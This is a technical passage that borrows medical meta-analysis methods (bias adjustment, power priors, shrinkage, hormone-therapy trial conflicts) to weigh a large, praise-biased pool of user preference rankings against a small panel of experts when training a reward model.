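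Rhodes and colleagues gave 12 assessors the harder task of giving a numerical range for the total bias of each trial in two meta-analyses. When the assessors worked from trial summaries alone, differences between trials explained only 16% and 19% of the variation in their answers. Most of the rest came from differences between assessors. When they also saw the distribution of bias in similar past trials, the share explained by differences between trials rose to between 53% and 81%.

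That is a large improvement in consistency, but it doesn't show that the answers became more accurate. People who look at the same curve tend to give similar answers whether or not the curve suits the trial, and no assessor gave a range outside the one shown. Opinions given without the data at least expressed more uncertainty, with a typical standard deviation of 0.16 for the first meta-analysis, compared with 0.09 for the data alone.

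The disagreement between past data and opinion affected the pooled results less than one might expect. For antidepressants in physically ill people, the odds ratio for improvement fell from 2.56 without adjustment to 2.30 using past data and 2.24 using opinion. The choice made more difference for immunoglobulin to prevent sepsis in newborns, where the odds ratio rose from 0.58 to 0.78 with past data but only to 0.67 with opinion, and both intervals then included 1.

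### Calibration tasks for feedback

The company can create cases where it knows the true answer, which medical reviewers can rarely do. The closest medical equivalent is a validation study. Villner and Bottai describe meta-analyses in which O'Rourke and colleagues corrected observational studies after separate research on self-reporting showed that the typical study overestimated the treatment's effect by 30%.

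The company could measure the bias towards long replies by adapting its test for praise, adding harmless filler rather than praise to one of two equally good replies. Suppose users pick the longer reply in 220 of 400 judgements, or 55%. The true gap is zero because the replies are equally good, so the bias is ln(0.55/0.45) = 0.20, with a standard error of 0.10.

If the company used 0.2 ± 0.1 as its prior, the pooled gap for worked examples would be 0.26. But the calibration pairs used filler, and a user who sees through filler may still be impressed by a page of irrelevant arithmetic, much as the lawyers favoured longer documents while people in another experiment slightly disliked padding. The company therefore has to add a variance for the difference between the calibration pairs and the real ones. Adding 0.08 gives a total variance of 0.01 + 0.08 = 0.09, and so the prior of 0.2 ± 0.3 from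 the worked example. A larger calibration task would reduce only the 0.01.

Researchers could replace the guess of 0.08 with an estimate by running a series of calibration tasks across many topics, interfaces and groups of users, and measuring how much the bias varies. The series would serve the same purpose as collections of trials in medicine. It would need many questions, each with both careful and hurried judgements, and a record of how the researchers gathered those judgements.

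Public data on feedback fall well short of this. In *Preference Data*, a chapter of his book on learning from human feedback, Lambert writes that as of 2026 no open model comes with fully open human preference data and the methods used to collect it. The largest recent releases of human preferences are Nvidia's HelpSteer data sets. Lambert also says that researchers have not thoroughly studied how small interface changes affect users, so a bias measured with one interface may not apply to another. For now, an outside analyst would have to rely on individual experiments, each measuring one or two biases in one setting. A company with its own users can run the calibration tasks itself.

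### Are the priors arbitrary?

Even with a calibration task, someone at the company had to choose the 0.08, so a colleague could reasonably object that the final answer depends on a made-up number. Turner and colleagues argued in their 2020 paper that making no adjustment is also an opinion, and an extremely strong one, because it assumes the bias is exactly zero. Sterne makes the same point in terms of the model. Plain pooling is the special case where the mean and all the variances of the bias are zero, and leaving out the flawed studies is the case where a variance is infinite. These two cases are the first and last rows of the company's table, and both are harder to defend than most of the rows between them.

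Leaving studies out also shrinks the evidence base. Turner and colleagues cite an earlier survey in which 43% of trials were judged to be at high risk of at least one type of bias, and a strict reviewer would exclude all of them. Yet most reviewers don't build their bias assessments into the statistical analysis. *Bayesian workflow for bias-adjustment model in meta-analysis* (2025) notes that random-effects models routinely handle heterogeneity, but that systematic bias is still harder to deal with. Adjusting for bias takes little work compared with running a trial. In the 2009 analysis, each assessor needed an hour per study and at least another hour to prepare, and the person completing the checklist needed three hours.

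The reply shows that no choice is neutral, but it doesn't justify 0.2 ± 0.3 over any other prior. A company that earns more when users are pleased might prefer a prior that assigns little bias to its user rankings, and could find assessors who agree. Turner and colleagues suggest that in politically sensitive cases, interested parties should approve the assessors in advance, and the analysts should publish the completed checklists and summaries of the ranges so that others can rerun the analysis with different ranges.

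Another safeguard is to use a set of priors instead of one, as in *A robust Bayesian bias‐adjusted random effects model for consideration of uncertainty* (2022). The analyst reports the lowest and highest pooled estimates across the set, and the distance between them shows how much the result depends on the choice of prior. In the worked example, the pooled gap ranges from 0.10 to 0.22 when the mean of the users' bias ranges from 0 to 0.4 with a standard deviation of 0.3. If the standard deviation can also be as low as 0.1, the highest gap rises to 0.42. The assessors' time is therefore better spent on judging how uncertain the bias is than on refining their best guess at its size.

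## Discounting a whole source with a power prior

Bias adjustment requires a mean and a variance for the bias of every source. An analyst who can't supply both can weaken a source with a single number instead. In 2000, the statisticians Joseph Ibrahim and Ming-Hui Chen proposed the power prior, which raises the likelihood of an outside data set to a power between 0 and 1. Chen, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *From priors to performance*, give the general definition, which for a single unknown quantity θ is

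prior for θ ∝ L(θ | outside data)^a × π₀(θ)

Here L is the likelihood and π₀ is an initial prior, usually a vague one. The discount exponent, a, sets how much the outside data count, from nothing at a = 0 to their full weight at a = 1. The analyst multiplies the power prior by the likelihood of the current data as usual. In medicine, the outside data mostly come from earlier trials and the current data from a new one. For the company, the users' rankings are the outside data and the experts' judgements are the current data.

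The exponent a makes each judgement count as a fraction of one. If each user favours the frank reply with probability p, the likelihood of 4,500 votes out of 10,000 is p^4,500 × (1 − p)^5,500. With a = 0.0025, this becomes p^11.25 × (1 − p)^13.75, as if only 25 users had voted. That 25, which is a times the number of judgements, is the source's effective sample size. Adding the experts' 18 votes out of 25 gives 29.25 out of 50, so the pooled share is 58.5% instead of the 45.1% from plain pooling.

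### Loss weights are exponents

Engineers train a reward model by minimizing a loss, which measures how badly the model fits the feedback. For the choice models described earlier, the usual loss is minus the logarithm of the likelihood. If an engineer multiplies the users' loss by a, the total is

total loss = −log L(experts) − a × log L(users)

Minimizing this is the same as maximizing L(experts) × L(users)^a. A fixed weight on the loss for one type of feedback is therefore a power prior with a fixed exponent. Training finds only the best-fitting reward function, not the whole posterior, so the engineer gets the power prior's estimate without its standard error.

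The weight equals the exponent only if each loss is a sum over judgements. If the engineer instead averages the loss within each source and gives the two averages equal weight, each of the 25 expert judgements counts 400 times as much as each of the 10,000 user judgements. The exponent on the user judgements is then 25/10,000, or 0.0025, as in the example above. An engineer could easily discount the user judgements this way without meaning to.

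A low weight also has no effect on the estimate where a source is the only evidence. If the experts judged only replies about investments, the reward model has only the users' rankings to learn from for replies about health, and the likelihood of those rankings peaks at the same rewards whatever the exponent. Unless the initial prior counteracts the users' liking for praise, the model will learn it in full for replies about health.

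### Why the exponent must shrink as a source grows

For normal data, choosing an exponent amounts to making an assumption about bias. Suppose a source gives an estimate y with sampling variance v. Its likelihood is proportional to exp(−(y − θ)²/(2v)), and raising this to the power a gives exp(−a(y − θ)²/(2v)), which is the likelihood of an estimate with variance v/a. A bias with mean zero and variance σ_b² would instead increase the variance to v + σ_b². The two are equal when

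a = v / (v + σ_b²)

Suppose the bias has a variance of 0.01 and each item has a variance of 1, so that n items have a sampling variance of 1/n.

| Items in the source | Correct exponent | Items it counts as | Items it counts as if a stays at 0.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 0.5 | 50 | 50 |
| 1,000 | 0.091 | 91 | 500 |
| 10,000 | 0.0099 | 99 | 5,000 |
| 100,000 | 0.0010 | 100 | 50,000 |

An engineer who tunes the weight on a pilot of 100 items will find that 0.5 works well. If the engineer keeps that weight when the source grows to 10,000 items, the source will have about 50 times as much influence as it should, and its standard error will appear to be 0.014 when it is really 0.10. The weight has to fall almost in inverse proportion to the source's size because the effective sample size can't exceed 1/σ_b², which is 100 items here. This limit is the single-source version of the ceiling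 in Welton and colleagues' model.

Shen, Psioda and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Connection Between the Normalized Power Prior and Bayesian Hierarchical Models*, give a closely related formula, which they credit to a 2006 paper by Chen and Ibrahim. In their model, the true values behind the outside and current data vary around a common mean with the same variance. The difference between them has twice that variance, which replaces σ_b².

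We can check the equivalence on the company's question about worked examples. The users' estimate had a variance of 0.0001, and the assessors gave their bias a standard deviation of 0.3. The exponent is therefore 0.0001/0.0901, or 0.0011, so the 42,500 judgements count as 47. The pooled gap is 0.22, the same as in the earlier analysis with a bias of 0 ± 0.3. The assessors actually believed that the bias was 0.2 ± 0.3, which gave a pooled gap of 0.16, but an exponent cannot represent the average bias of 0.2.

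### Rationality, exponents and bias terms

An analyst who distrusts a source can lower its rationality coefficient β, lower its exponent or add a bias term. All three reduce the source's weight, so they are easy to confuse, but they differ in their effect on its estimate.

Suppose 75 out of 100 people prefer reply A to reply B. At β = 1, this implies a reward gap of ln(0.75/0.25), or 1.10. A trusted source puts the gap at 0.20, with a variance of 0.10. The table pools the two estimates by inverse-variance weighting.

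| Treatment of the 100 judgements | Their estimated gap | Variance | Gap after pooling |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full weight, β = 1 | 1.10 | 0.053 | 0.79 |
| β = 0.5 | 2.20 | 0.213 | 0.84 |
| Exponent of 0.5 | 1.10 | 0.107 | 0.63 |
| Bias of 0 ± 0.23 | 1.10 | 0.107 | 0.63 |
| Bias of 0.5 ± 0.23 | 0.60 | 0.107 | 0.39 |

Halving β quarters a source's weight but doubles its estimate, as explained earlier, so here it moves the pooled gap away from the trusted source's estimate. It also doesn't reduce the evidence that A is better, since the source's estimate is still 4.8 standard errors above zero. Changing β is appropriate when people choose erratically, but not when they lean in one direction.

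An exponent of 0.5 leaves the source's estimate at 1.10 and doubles its variance, as would a bias term with mean zero and the same added variance. The pooled gap moves towards the trusted source only because that source now has a larger share of the weight. Only a bias term with a non-zero mean subtracts the expected bias from the source's own estimate. This moves the estimate towards the truth if the analyst has the direction of the bias right and doesn't greatly overstate its size.

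### Learning the exponent from the data

Instead of fixing the exponent, an analyst can treat it as unknown, give it a prior of its own, and let the agreement between the two data sets determine how much to borrow. The joint prior has to include a normalizing factor:

prior for θ and a = [L(θ | outside data)^a × π₀(θ) / c(a)] × π(a)

where c(a) is the integral of L^a × π₀ over all values of θ. Statisticians call this the normalized power prior, and π(a) is usually a beta distribution, a flexible family of distributions between 0 and 1.

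Leaving out c(a) makes the answer depend on irrelevant details of how the company stores its data. Han, Ye and Wang (2022) explain in *A Study on the Power Parameter in Power Prior Bayesian Analysis* that multiplying a likelihood by a constant should not change the result, but without c(a) the constant enters the analysis raised to the power a. If the company stores its users' votes as a list of 10,000 separate choices, the highest likelihood is about e^−6,881. If it stores only the total, the highest likelihood is about 0.008. Both contain the same information about p, but with the list the analysis would push a almost to zero however well users and experts agreed.

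Chen and colleagues note that the factor c(a) usually has no formula, so analysts estimate it by simulation at several values of a and interpolate. This would be very difficult for a neural network with billions of parameters. Han and colleagues show that c(a) can also be infinite when a is small and the initial prior is improper, meaning that it doesn't integrate to one. In a linear regression with p coefficients, unknown noise and a standard uninformative prior, a must exceed p/n₀, where n₀ is the size of the outside data set. With 200 coefficients and 10,000 items, a would have to exceed 0.02, which rules out the 0.0099 in the table above. A proper initial prior avoids this problem.

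Even when the calculation works, the exponent doesn't behave as one might hope. Shen, Carvalho and colleagues (2024), in *Optimal Priors for the Discounting Parameter of the Normalized Power Prior*, proved two results for generalized linear models, a class that includes the Bradley–Terry model. They let both data sets grow while keeping the ratio of their sizes fixed. If the two estimates differ by any fixed amount, however small, the posterior distribution of a collapses to zero. If the two data sets agree completely, the distribution doesn't collapse to one. For a single parameter, it approaches

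π(a) × √(ra/(ra + 1)), rescaled to a total probability of one

where r is the size of the outside data set divided by the size of the current one. With equal sizes and a uniform prior, unlimited data in perfect agreement raise the average exponent only from 0.50 to 0.58. The effect is stronger with more parameters, and with very many matching coefficients the exponent does approach one.

Pawel, Aust and colleagues (2023), in *Normalized power priors always discount historical data*, had already found the second problem for normal and binomial data. If the prior on a is a beta distribution with parameters p and q, it can shift no further than a beta distribution with parameters p + ½ and q, even if the old and new data agree perfectly. In their example, two trials of fidaxomicin and vancomycin, drugs for a bacterial diarrhoea, gave risk ratios of 1.16 and 1.17 with almost identical intervals,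 yet the distribution of a hardly moved from its uniform prior.

They suggest an intuitive reason. With normal data, a fixed exponent corresponds to a fixed variance between data sets, and two data sets provide only one difference from which to estimate that variance. Adding patients to either trial makes the estimate of that difference more precise but doesn't provide a second difference. The company had the same problem when it tried to estimate τ² from two sources.

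### A learned exponent for the company

For normal data, the probability of each exponent is proportional to

π(a) × N(difference | 0, s² + v/a)

where N is the normal density, the difference is between the two estimates, s² is the variance of the current estimate and v that of the outside one. The experts' gap of 0.94 has a variance of 0.198 and the users' gap of −0.20 has a variance of 0.0004, so the difference is 1.14.

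With a uniform prior on a, these figures lower the average exponent only from 0.50 to 0.48, although the sources differ by 27 percentage points and the method is supposed to borrow less when sources conflict. The exponent has an 87% chance of exceeding 0.1, in which case the users' data count as more than 1,000 judgements. The pooled gap is about −0.18, so the company would still choose the agreeable reply.

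This happens partly because 25 expert judgements are too few to make the conflict conclusive. With 2,500 in the same proportions, the exponent would almost certainly be below 0.01, consistent with the proof by Shen, Carvalho and colleagues. The uniform prior also contributes, because it favours small biases. An exponent above 0.1 implies a bias variance below 9v, which for the users means a standard deviation below 0.06. A uniform prior therefore assigns a 90% probability to the users' bias being that small, and the assumed bias shrinks as the company collects more rankings.

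A better approach is to start with a prior on the variance of the bias and convert it into a prior on a, using the work of Shen, Psioda and colleagues. If the company thinks the users' bias has a standard deviation of about 0.5, the corresponding exponent is about 0.0016. Another option, from Shen, Carvalho and colleagues, is to name the largest tolerable difference between the sources, then choose the beta prior that best balances borrowing when the sources agree against limiting it when they differ by that amount.

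### The best exponent for prediction

Whether it matters that a learned exponent goes to zero depends on what the exponent ought to be. Reznik (2026), in *The Optimal Discounting Parameter of the Power Prior under Predictive Log-Loss*, derived a formula for this. The criterion is how well the power prior predicts the current data before they arrive, with a penalty equal to minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to what then happened. For a model with d parameters and n₀ outside observations, the best exponent is

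a = d / (2n₀D + d)

where D is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence per observation between the process behind the outside data and the one behind the current data. The effective sample size, E, satisfies

1/E = 1/n₀ + 2D/d

If D is zero, the analyst should pool the outside data in full. Otherwise, E is at most d/(2D), no matter how large the outside source is.

The formula balances two effects of raising the exponent a. A higher exponent makes the prior more precise, which reduces the penalty in proportion to the logarithm of a, but it also concentrates the prior around a value that is wrong because of bias and noise, which raises the penalty in proportion to a. For a single normal mean with unit variance, D is half the squared bias, so the formula becomes v/(v + bias²). This has the same form as the earlier result, with the square of the actual bias in place of the variance of an uncertain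 bias.

When the bias is uncertain, the relevant quantity is its expected square, because the loss is proportional to D. In the worked examples, a bias of 0.2 ± 0.3 has an expected square of 0.2² + 0.3², or 0.13, which lowers the exponent from 0.0011 to 0.0008. The pooled gap is then 0.19, closer to the bias-adjusted 0.16 than the earlier 0.22. But this discards about a third of the users' remaining influence, which the company could have kept by subtracting the 0.2 instead.

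If the true share for frank and agreeable replies is 70% and the users' share is 45%, D is 0.135 and the users' rankings can never count for more than 3.7 judgements. This matches the calculation at the start, where four unbiased judgements had a smaller error than 10,000 biased ones.

Reznik's proof of the general formula assumes standard smoothness conditions and a borrowed sample that is large in absolute terms but small compared with the current data. The company's 3.7 borrowed judgements and 25 experts hardly meet these size requirements. For counts in categories, such as votes for one reply or another, Reznik's analysis also covers borrowed samples that are large relative to the current data. Exact calculations for yes-or-no data suggest that the formula is accurate even when little is borrowed. With 1,000 outside observations at a rate of 30%, 4,096 current ones and a true rate of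 50%, the formula gives 0.0060 and the exact optimum is 0.0054. Using the exact optimum instead of counting the outside data in full reduces the penalty from 67.4 to 3.2 nats (natural-logarithm units).

By this standard, an exponent that goes to zero is correct, because the effective sample size can level off while the exponent keeps falling. Pawel and colleagues were dissatisfied that, even with unlimited current data, estimates three standard errors apart give a distribution for the exponent that is only slightly peaked around 0.1. But v/(v + bias²) is also 0.1 when the bias is three standard errors, so the peak is in the right place and their complaint is about the spread. When the sources agree fully, the exponent's failure to reach one causes a real but small loss, about 0.1 nats per parameter if it stops at 0.5.

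Reznik also found that discounting all the outside data is better than keeping a random subset at full weight, by up to half a nat per parameter, because a small subset adds noise of its own. The company also doesn't need to reduce the exponent as experts' judgements accumulate, because their growing number already dilutes the users' influence and a falling exponent would count that dilution twice. That result assumes the quantity being estimated stays the same over time.

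D is an input to the formula, and Reznik leaves open how to estimate it within the analysis. The paper suggests that an order-of-magnitude estimate is enough, but by its own formula an error of that size can matter. An exponent ten times too low adds a penalty of 0.7 nats per parameter, while one ten times too high adds 3.3, which is more than the whole penalty at the optimum in the example above. It is therefore safer to guess low, as with β.

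### Robust, commensurate and source-specific priors

Other priors also reduce borrowing when the current data conflict with the outside data. The meta-analytic-predictive prior needs several outside sources. The analyst fits a random-effects model to them and uses it to predict the true value in a new study, and this prediction becomes the prior. Ohigashi, Murasaki and Gosho (2026), in *Posterior Quantification of Borrowing from Multiple Historical Control Data*, give the robust version as

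prior = (1 − w) × prediction from outside sources + w × vague prior

The data then update w. Each part of the prior gains or loses weight according to how much probability it assigned to the current result. Suppose the prediction from several groups of users is −0.20 ± 0.3, the vague prior is 0 ± 2, and w is 0.2. The experts' estimate of 0.94 raises w to 0.36, and the pooled gap is 0.42, compared with 0.16 without the vague part. The prior responds to the conflict, but the analyst has to choose the initial w and the width of the vague part.

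A commensurate prior centres the current true value on the outside one:

current value ~ N(outside value, 1/τ)

Here τ is a precision, not the between-study standard deviation from earlier. If the analyst fixes τ, this is the zero-mean bias model again with σ_b² = 1/τ. Normally τ has its own prior. Chen and colleagues describe a spike-and-slab prior, under which the data determine whether borrowing is nearly complete or much weaker. With several sources, Ohigashi and colleagues write each source's true value as the current value plus its own bias. They describe a horseshoe prior on these biases, which pulls most of them close to zero but allows a few to be large. This suits a collection with only one or two unsound sources. It would suit the company less well if every group of users likes praise.

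An analyst can also give each source its own exponent:

prior for θ ∝ π₀(θ) × L₁(θ)^a₁ × L₂(θ)^a₂ × …

The exponents can have independent priors or come from a shared beta distribution, so that learning about one source informs the others. Treating them as independent can give outside sources too much weight. In the hierarchical model of Shen, Psioda and colleagues, suppose each true value varies around the common mean with a variance of 0.01 and each item has a variance of 1. One outside source of unlimited size then counts as 50 items. Ten such sources would count as 500 if their exponents were calculated separately, but the theorem that links the exponents gives only 91, and no number of sources can exceed 100. This limit exists because the current true value also varies around the common mean, and more outside data can't reduce that uncertainty.

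### Weights from risk-of-bias ratings

Some reviewers still set weights by hand, much like the quality scores described earlier. Zong, Yang and colleagues (2025) did so in *Efficacy of therapies for intermediate-stage hepatocellular carcinoma*, a meta-analysis of 38 liver cancer studies, most of them retrospective. They gave randomized trials a weight of 1 and weighted the other studies by their risk of bias. They say a higher risk gets a lower weight, but the weights they list are 25% for low risk, 50% for moderate and 75% for high. The list is probably in the wrong order, but if they applied it as printed, the high-risk studies had three times the weight of the low-risk ones.

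The scheme would have a deeper problem even with the order corrected. If a weight multiplies a study's inverse variance, it is a fixed exponent, and we can work out what it assumes about bias by rearranging the earlier formula:

σ_b² = v × (1 − a)/a

Giving a study a weight of 25% amounts to assuming that its bias variance is three times its sampling variance. If a study of 100 patients and a study of 10,000 have the same rating, the larger study's typical bias is therefore assumed to be a tenth of the smaller one's. But recruiting more patients from the same hospital records doesn't reduce bias. A rating is more useful as a guide to the bias variance, σ_b², which the analyst can then add to each study's own sampling variance.

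Hand-set weights also help little where the evidence is thinnest. The treatment that ranked first for survival in Zong and colleagues' analysis rested on one retrospective study of 150 patients, which estimated the hazard ratio (the relative rate of death) at 0.24. A lower weight could widen the interval around that estimate, here 0.06 to 0.91, but could not change the estimate itself.

### Drug regulators on borrowing

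Regulators have had to decide how far a company may rely on outside data when it seeks approval for a drug. The most detailed recent advice is in *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drug and Biological Products*, a non-binding draft that the US Food and Drug Administration issued in January 2026. It uses trials in children to explain why outside data should be discounted. If a company used its adult results at full weight, those results would often meet the criteria for success by themselves, whatever happened in the children's trial.

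The FDA does not recommend a particular exponent. It calls fixed-exponent power priors simple but warns that they may perform worse than methods that borrow less when the sources conflict. Those methods have more settings to justify, including how fast borrowing should decline as the sources diverge. For any method, the FDA wants companies to specify the prior in advance, report its effective sample size, and simulate a range of conflicts, including one where the drug has no effect in the target population. It also says that deciding how to borrow before seeing the outside results can be an advantage. Turner and colleagues give similar advice about judging bias.

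European regulators are at an earlier stage. The European Medicines Agency (EMA) held a workshop in June 2025 that focused particularly on the limits of borrowing in small populations. EMA's *Concept Paper for the Development of a Reflection Paper* (2026), published in January, acknowledges that the agency's position on Bayesian methods in confirmatory trials is unclear. The questions it lists include how much weight prior information carries relative to a study's own data. The agency plans a draft answer for September 2027 and a final one for June 2028. EMA's *Concept Paper on the Development of a Reflection Paper* (2026), also a preliminary document, covers trials whose control group comes entirely from outside data. Other guidance, still in development, will cover the use of outside data to supplement a randomized trial.

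The FDA's preference for methods that respond to conflict is reasonable for a trial with hundreds of patients, but the company's 25 expert judgements are too few to reveal most conflicts. The draft also mentions including a bias parameter when there is reliable evidence of the bias's size, and this option suits the company better. The company could get that evidence from a calibration task, or by having experts judge some of the same pairs as its users.

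## Using a small trusted source to correct a large one

If experts judge a random sample of the pairs that users have already ranked, the company can estimate the users' bias from the difference and subtract it from all the rankings. The experts then serve as a trusted source, one whose design gives reason to think its bias is negligible. Such sources are often small. In medicine, the trusted source is often a randomized trial, used alongside a much larger observational study. The best-known conflict between the two concerns hormone therapy, and it shows why an analyst should find out what a difference consists of before subtracting it.

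### Hormone therapy and heart disease

Women can take hormones after menopause to relieve symptoms such as hot flushes. Observational studies suggested that the hormones also protected the heart. According to *Advances in hormone replacement therapy*, across more than 40 of these studies, women who had used hormones had a 40–50% lower risk of coronary heart disease than women who never had.

The Women's Health Initiative, a large American trial, then randomly assigned women aged 50 to 79 to a combination of oestrogen and progestin or to a placebo. *Risks, Benefits, and Treatment Modalities of Menopausal Hormone Therapy* gives a hazard ratio for heart disease of 1.29 (95% interval 1.02 to 1.63), so the treated women developed it at a 29% higher rate. On the log scale, this is about seven of the trial's standard errors from the middle of the observational range, which is too far for chance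 to explain.

Confounding was an obvious possible explanation. *Assessing observational studies of medical treatments* notes that women's ideas about youth and femininity greatly influence whether they take hormones, and that these ideas may be associated with unmeasured factors affecting health. It also cites a study in which adjusting for socioeconomic status gave results similar to those of the trials.

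The two kinds of study also made different comparisons. According to *Core Concepts in Pharmacoepidemiology*, the observational studies compared time on hormones with time off them, while the trial compared women who started hormones with women who took a placebo. This difference matters if the risk is highest soon after starting, because women who fall ill early may never be counted among the long-term users. An earlier trial in women who already had heart disease found this pattern, with a hazard ratio of 1.52 in the first year, 0.67 in years four and five, and 0.99 overall, according to *Menopausal Hormone Therapy and Cardiovascular Risk*. The yearly figures are less reliable than the overall one, because the women still in the trial after several years are no longer the full groups that were randomized.

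Finally, the women in the trial were 63 on average, and many were long past menopause. *Advances in hormone replacement therapy* gives the trial's relative risk by time since menopause. It was 0.89 for women within 10 years of menopause, 1.22 for those 10 to 19 years past it, and 1.71 for those 20 or more years past it.

The Nurses' Health Study was one of the observational studies that had suggested a benefit. In *Observational studies analyzed like randomized experiments*, Hernán, Alonso and colleagues (2008) reanalysed it as if it were the trial. They divided it into a sequence of imaginary trials. In each one, they compared eligible women who started combined therapy with those who didn't, and kept every woman in her original group even if she later stopped or started therapy. The hazard ratio was now 1.42 (0.92 to 2.20) for the first two years and 0.96 (0.78 to 1.18) for the whole follow-up.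 It was 0.84 for women within 10 years of menopause and 1.12 for the others.

Hernán and colleagues conclude that time since menopause and length of follow-up could largely explain the conflict. Their intervals all include 1, so the reanalysis is better evidence against the large benefit reported in earlier studies than for a benefit in younger women. But it suggests that much of the difference was external bias, because the studies addressed different questions. An analyst who attributed the whole difference to confounding and subtracted it would have applied an estimate for women of 63 to women of 52.

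Newer studies also suggest that the timing of hormone therapy matters. In *Hormone Replacement Therapy and Cardiovascular Outcomes by Race and Ethnicity*, women who started within five years of menopause had a hazard ratio of 0.72 for major cardiovascular events, compared with 0.92, with an interval that included 1, for those who started later. That study is observational, so confounding could still make the hormones look better than they are. *Contemporary hormone therapy does not worsen cardiovascular risk* (Swain, 2026) reports a long-term study that found no increase in heart attacks, strokes, blood clots or deaths among women aged 45 to 59. The FDA began removing its most prominent warnings from hormone products in November 2025.

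Pooling the original results would have hidden all this. Villner and Bottai describe a common approach, a hierarchical model that gives trials and observational studies separate averages and treats those averages as random draws around an overall mean. If the two designs disagree strongly, the model gives them nearly equal weight. Here the overall hazard ratio would be about 0.84, which matches neither the observational studies nor the trial. The model also treats the two designs as exchangeable, although the analysts had several reasons to expect a difference.

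*Combined analysis of women's health initiative* (2006) made better use of the conflict between trial and observational results. It measured the difference between the two for oestrogen plus progestin, used that difference to adjust the observational estimate for oestrogen alone, and compared the adjusted estimate with a separate trial of oestrogen. The adjustment assumes that the bias is similar for both treatments. The company makes a similar assumption whenever it measures a bias on one set of pairs and subtracts it from the results on another.

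### What randomization can do for feedback

A company collecting feedback can let chance decide several things.

| What chance decides | How the company would do it | What this achieves |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Inputs | Draw messages at random from all those that describe flawed plans | Staff can't favour messages with obvious flaws |
| Options shown | Pick at random which reply in a pair to lengthen or to add praise to | Length and praise no longer go along with quality |
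| Presentation order | Toss a coin for which reply comes first | A habit of clicking the first reply favours neither kind |
| Annotators | Assign each pair at random to an expert or a user | Experts and users judge comparable pairs |
| Feedback type | Ask at random for a comparison or a critique | The difference between types is no longer mixed up with the difference between topics |

Randomization can also measure a bias that depends on conditions the company controls. Suppose it makes a random half of its users wait two minutes and read the facts before voting, and 60% of them vote for the frank reply, compared with 45% of the other users. Haste then lowers the frank reply's log-odds by about 0.6.

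Randomization can't remove a liking for praise that every annotator shares. An experiment that adds praise to randomly chosen replies measures how much praise affects votes. But whether those votes are mistakes depends on the target question, and the company needs a source it trusts to answer that question.

### Testing for conflict before pooling

The simplest way to use a trusted source is to test whether it conflicts with the large one. If the trusted estimate has standard error s and the large source's estimate has variance v, the analyst computes

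z = (trusted estimate − large estimate) / √(s² + v)

If z is beyond ±1.96, the analyst uses only the trusted source. Otherwise, the analyst pools the two sources by inverse-variance weighting. For the company's original data, z is 1.14/0.445, or about 2.6. This indicates a conflict, so the company discards its 10,000 rankings.

The test assumes that both sources cover the same pairs or the same population, and that any bias is either negligible or large enough to detect. A small trusted source can detect only large biases. If the users' true bias is 1.05, a test with a panel of 25 experts will miss it about one time in three. The company will then pool the two sources, and the users' feedback will mostly determine the result.

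The table gives the typical error of the final estimate, as a multiple of the trusted source's standard error, when the large source has almost no noise. The last column is for a method called shrinkage.

| Bias of the large source | Chance that the test detects it | Error, trusted source alone | Error, test then pool | Error, shrinkage |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 5% | 1.00 | 0.53 | 0.58 |
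| 1 standard error | 17% | 1.00 | 1.12 | 0.93 |
| 2 standard errors | 52% | 1.00 | 1.56 | 1.21 |
| 3 standard errors | 85% | 1.00 | 1.40 | 1.19 |

Testing helps when there is no bias, but when the bias is one to three standard errors, the company would do better to ignore its users. With 25 experts, that range is about 0.4 to 1.3 in log-odds, enough to turn an even split into a share of 61% to 79%. The reported standard error after pooling is tiny, so the analyst sees no sign of the problem. Collecting more rankings shrinks the standard error further but doesn't noticeably improve the test, because almost all the noise in z comes from the experts.

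### Shrinking towards the trusted estimate

Shrinkage replaces the all-or-nothing decision with a gradual one:

estimate = trusted + w × (large − trusted), where w = s² / (s² + v + σ_b²)

With a fixed bias variance σ_b², this is the zero-mean bias model from the discussion of power priors. The new step is to estimate σ_b² from the difference between the two estimates. If d is that difference and v is negligible, the natural estimate is d² − s², so w is s²/d², or 1 if d is smaller than s.

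The trusted estimate then moves by s²/d, so a badly biased source has little influence. The move can never exceed s, the standard error of the trusted source. For the company, w is 0.15, and the experts' gap of 0.94 falls to 0.77, equivalent to a share of 68%.

As the table shows, shrinkage is safer than testing unless there is no bias at all, but it can still do worse than the trusted source alone because one difference is little evidence about the size of a bias. Analysts can do better when they estimate several quantities at once. The statisticians Willard James and Charles Stein proved in 1961 that with three or more quantities, measured with equal and independent normal errors, a common shrinkage factor can reduce the total squared error on average, whatever the biases are. For K quantities, the factor is

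w = (K − 2)s² / Σd²

Suppose the company estimates how much each of five features of a reply adds to its reward, and each expert estimate has a standard error of 0.1. Experts and users differ by 0.5 on length and by 0.1, 0.1, 0.05 and 0.05 on the other four. The factor is only 0.11, because the disagreement about length makes the users look unreliable on all five features. If the company treats length separately, the factor for the other four is 0.8.

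A common factor works best when the biases are similar in size. Shrinkage also needs an estimate from the trusted source for every quantity the company wants to know.

### Learning the bias and subtracting it

Kallus, Puli and Shalit (2018), in *Removing Hidden Confounding by Experimental Grounding*, deal with the case where the trusted source covers only part of the ground. They want to know how a treatment's effect varies with a patient's features x, such as age. They have a large observational study that may be confounded and a small trial, perhaps on a different population. Their method has three steps:

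1. Estimate the effect at each x from the observational study alone, with any standard method. Call this ω(x).
2. On the trial's patients, fit the difference between the true effect and ω(x) as a linear function of the features, k·x.
3. Add the correction everywhere, so the final estimate is ω(x) + k·x.

Nobody can observe the treatment's true effect on a patient, because each patient either gets the treatment or doesn't. The second step therefore uses a substitute, which randomization makes possible. If each patient has a 50% chance of treatment, the analyst doubles the outcomes of treated patients and multiplies the outcomes of untreated ones by −2. When treated patients average 10 and untreated ones 8, the transformed outcomes average (20 − 16)/2, or 2, which is the true effect. The substitute is very noisy for any one patient but right on average at every x.

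The observational study has to include patients like those in the trial, but the trial can include only some of the kinds of patients in the observational study. The bias therefore has to follow the assumed form for all patients, including kinds that aren't in the trial. The trial's patients also have to vary enough in every feature to determine k, and patients with the same features have to respond in the same way in both studies. Under these and some milder conditions, Kallus and colleagues prove that the final estimate approaches the true effect as both studies grow.

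They argue that it is safer to assume that the bias is linear than that the effect is, since the effect may be complicated even if the bias is simple. Assuming a linear bias is also weaker than the usual assumption of no bias, which is the special case k = 0. But fitting k to a small trial adds noise, so correcting for a bias that doesn't exist can make the estimate worse.

In a simulation where the trial covered only a third of the range of x, the method recovered the effect reasonably well across the whole range, even though the effect's curve was hard to see within that third. However, the simulated bias was exactly linear.

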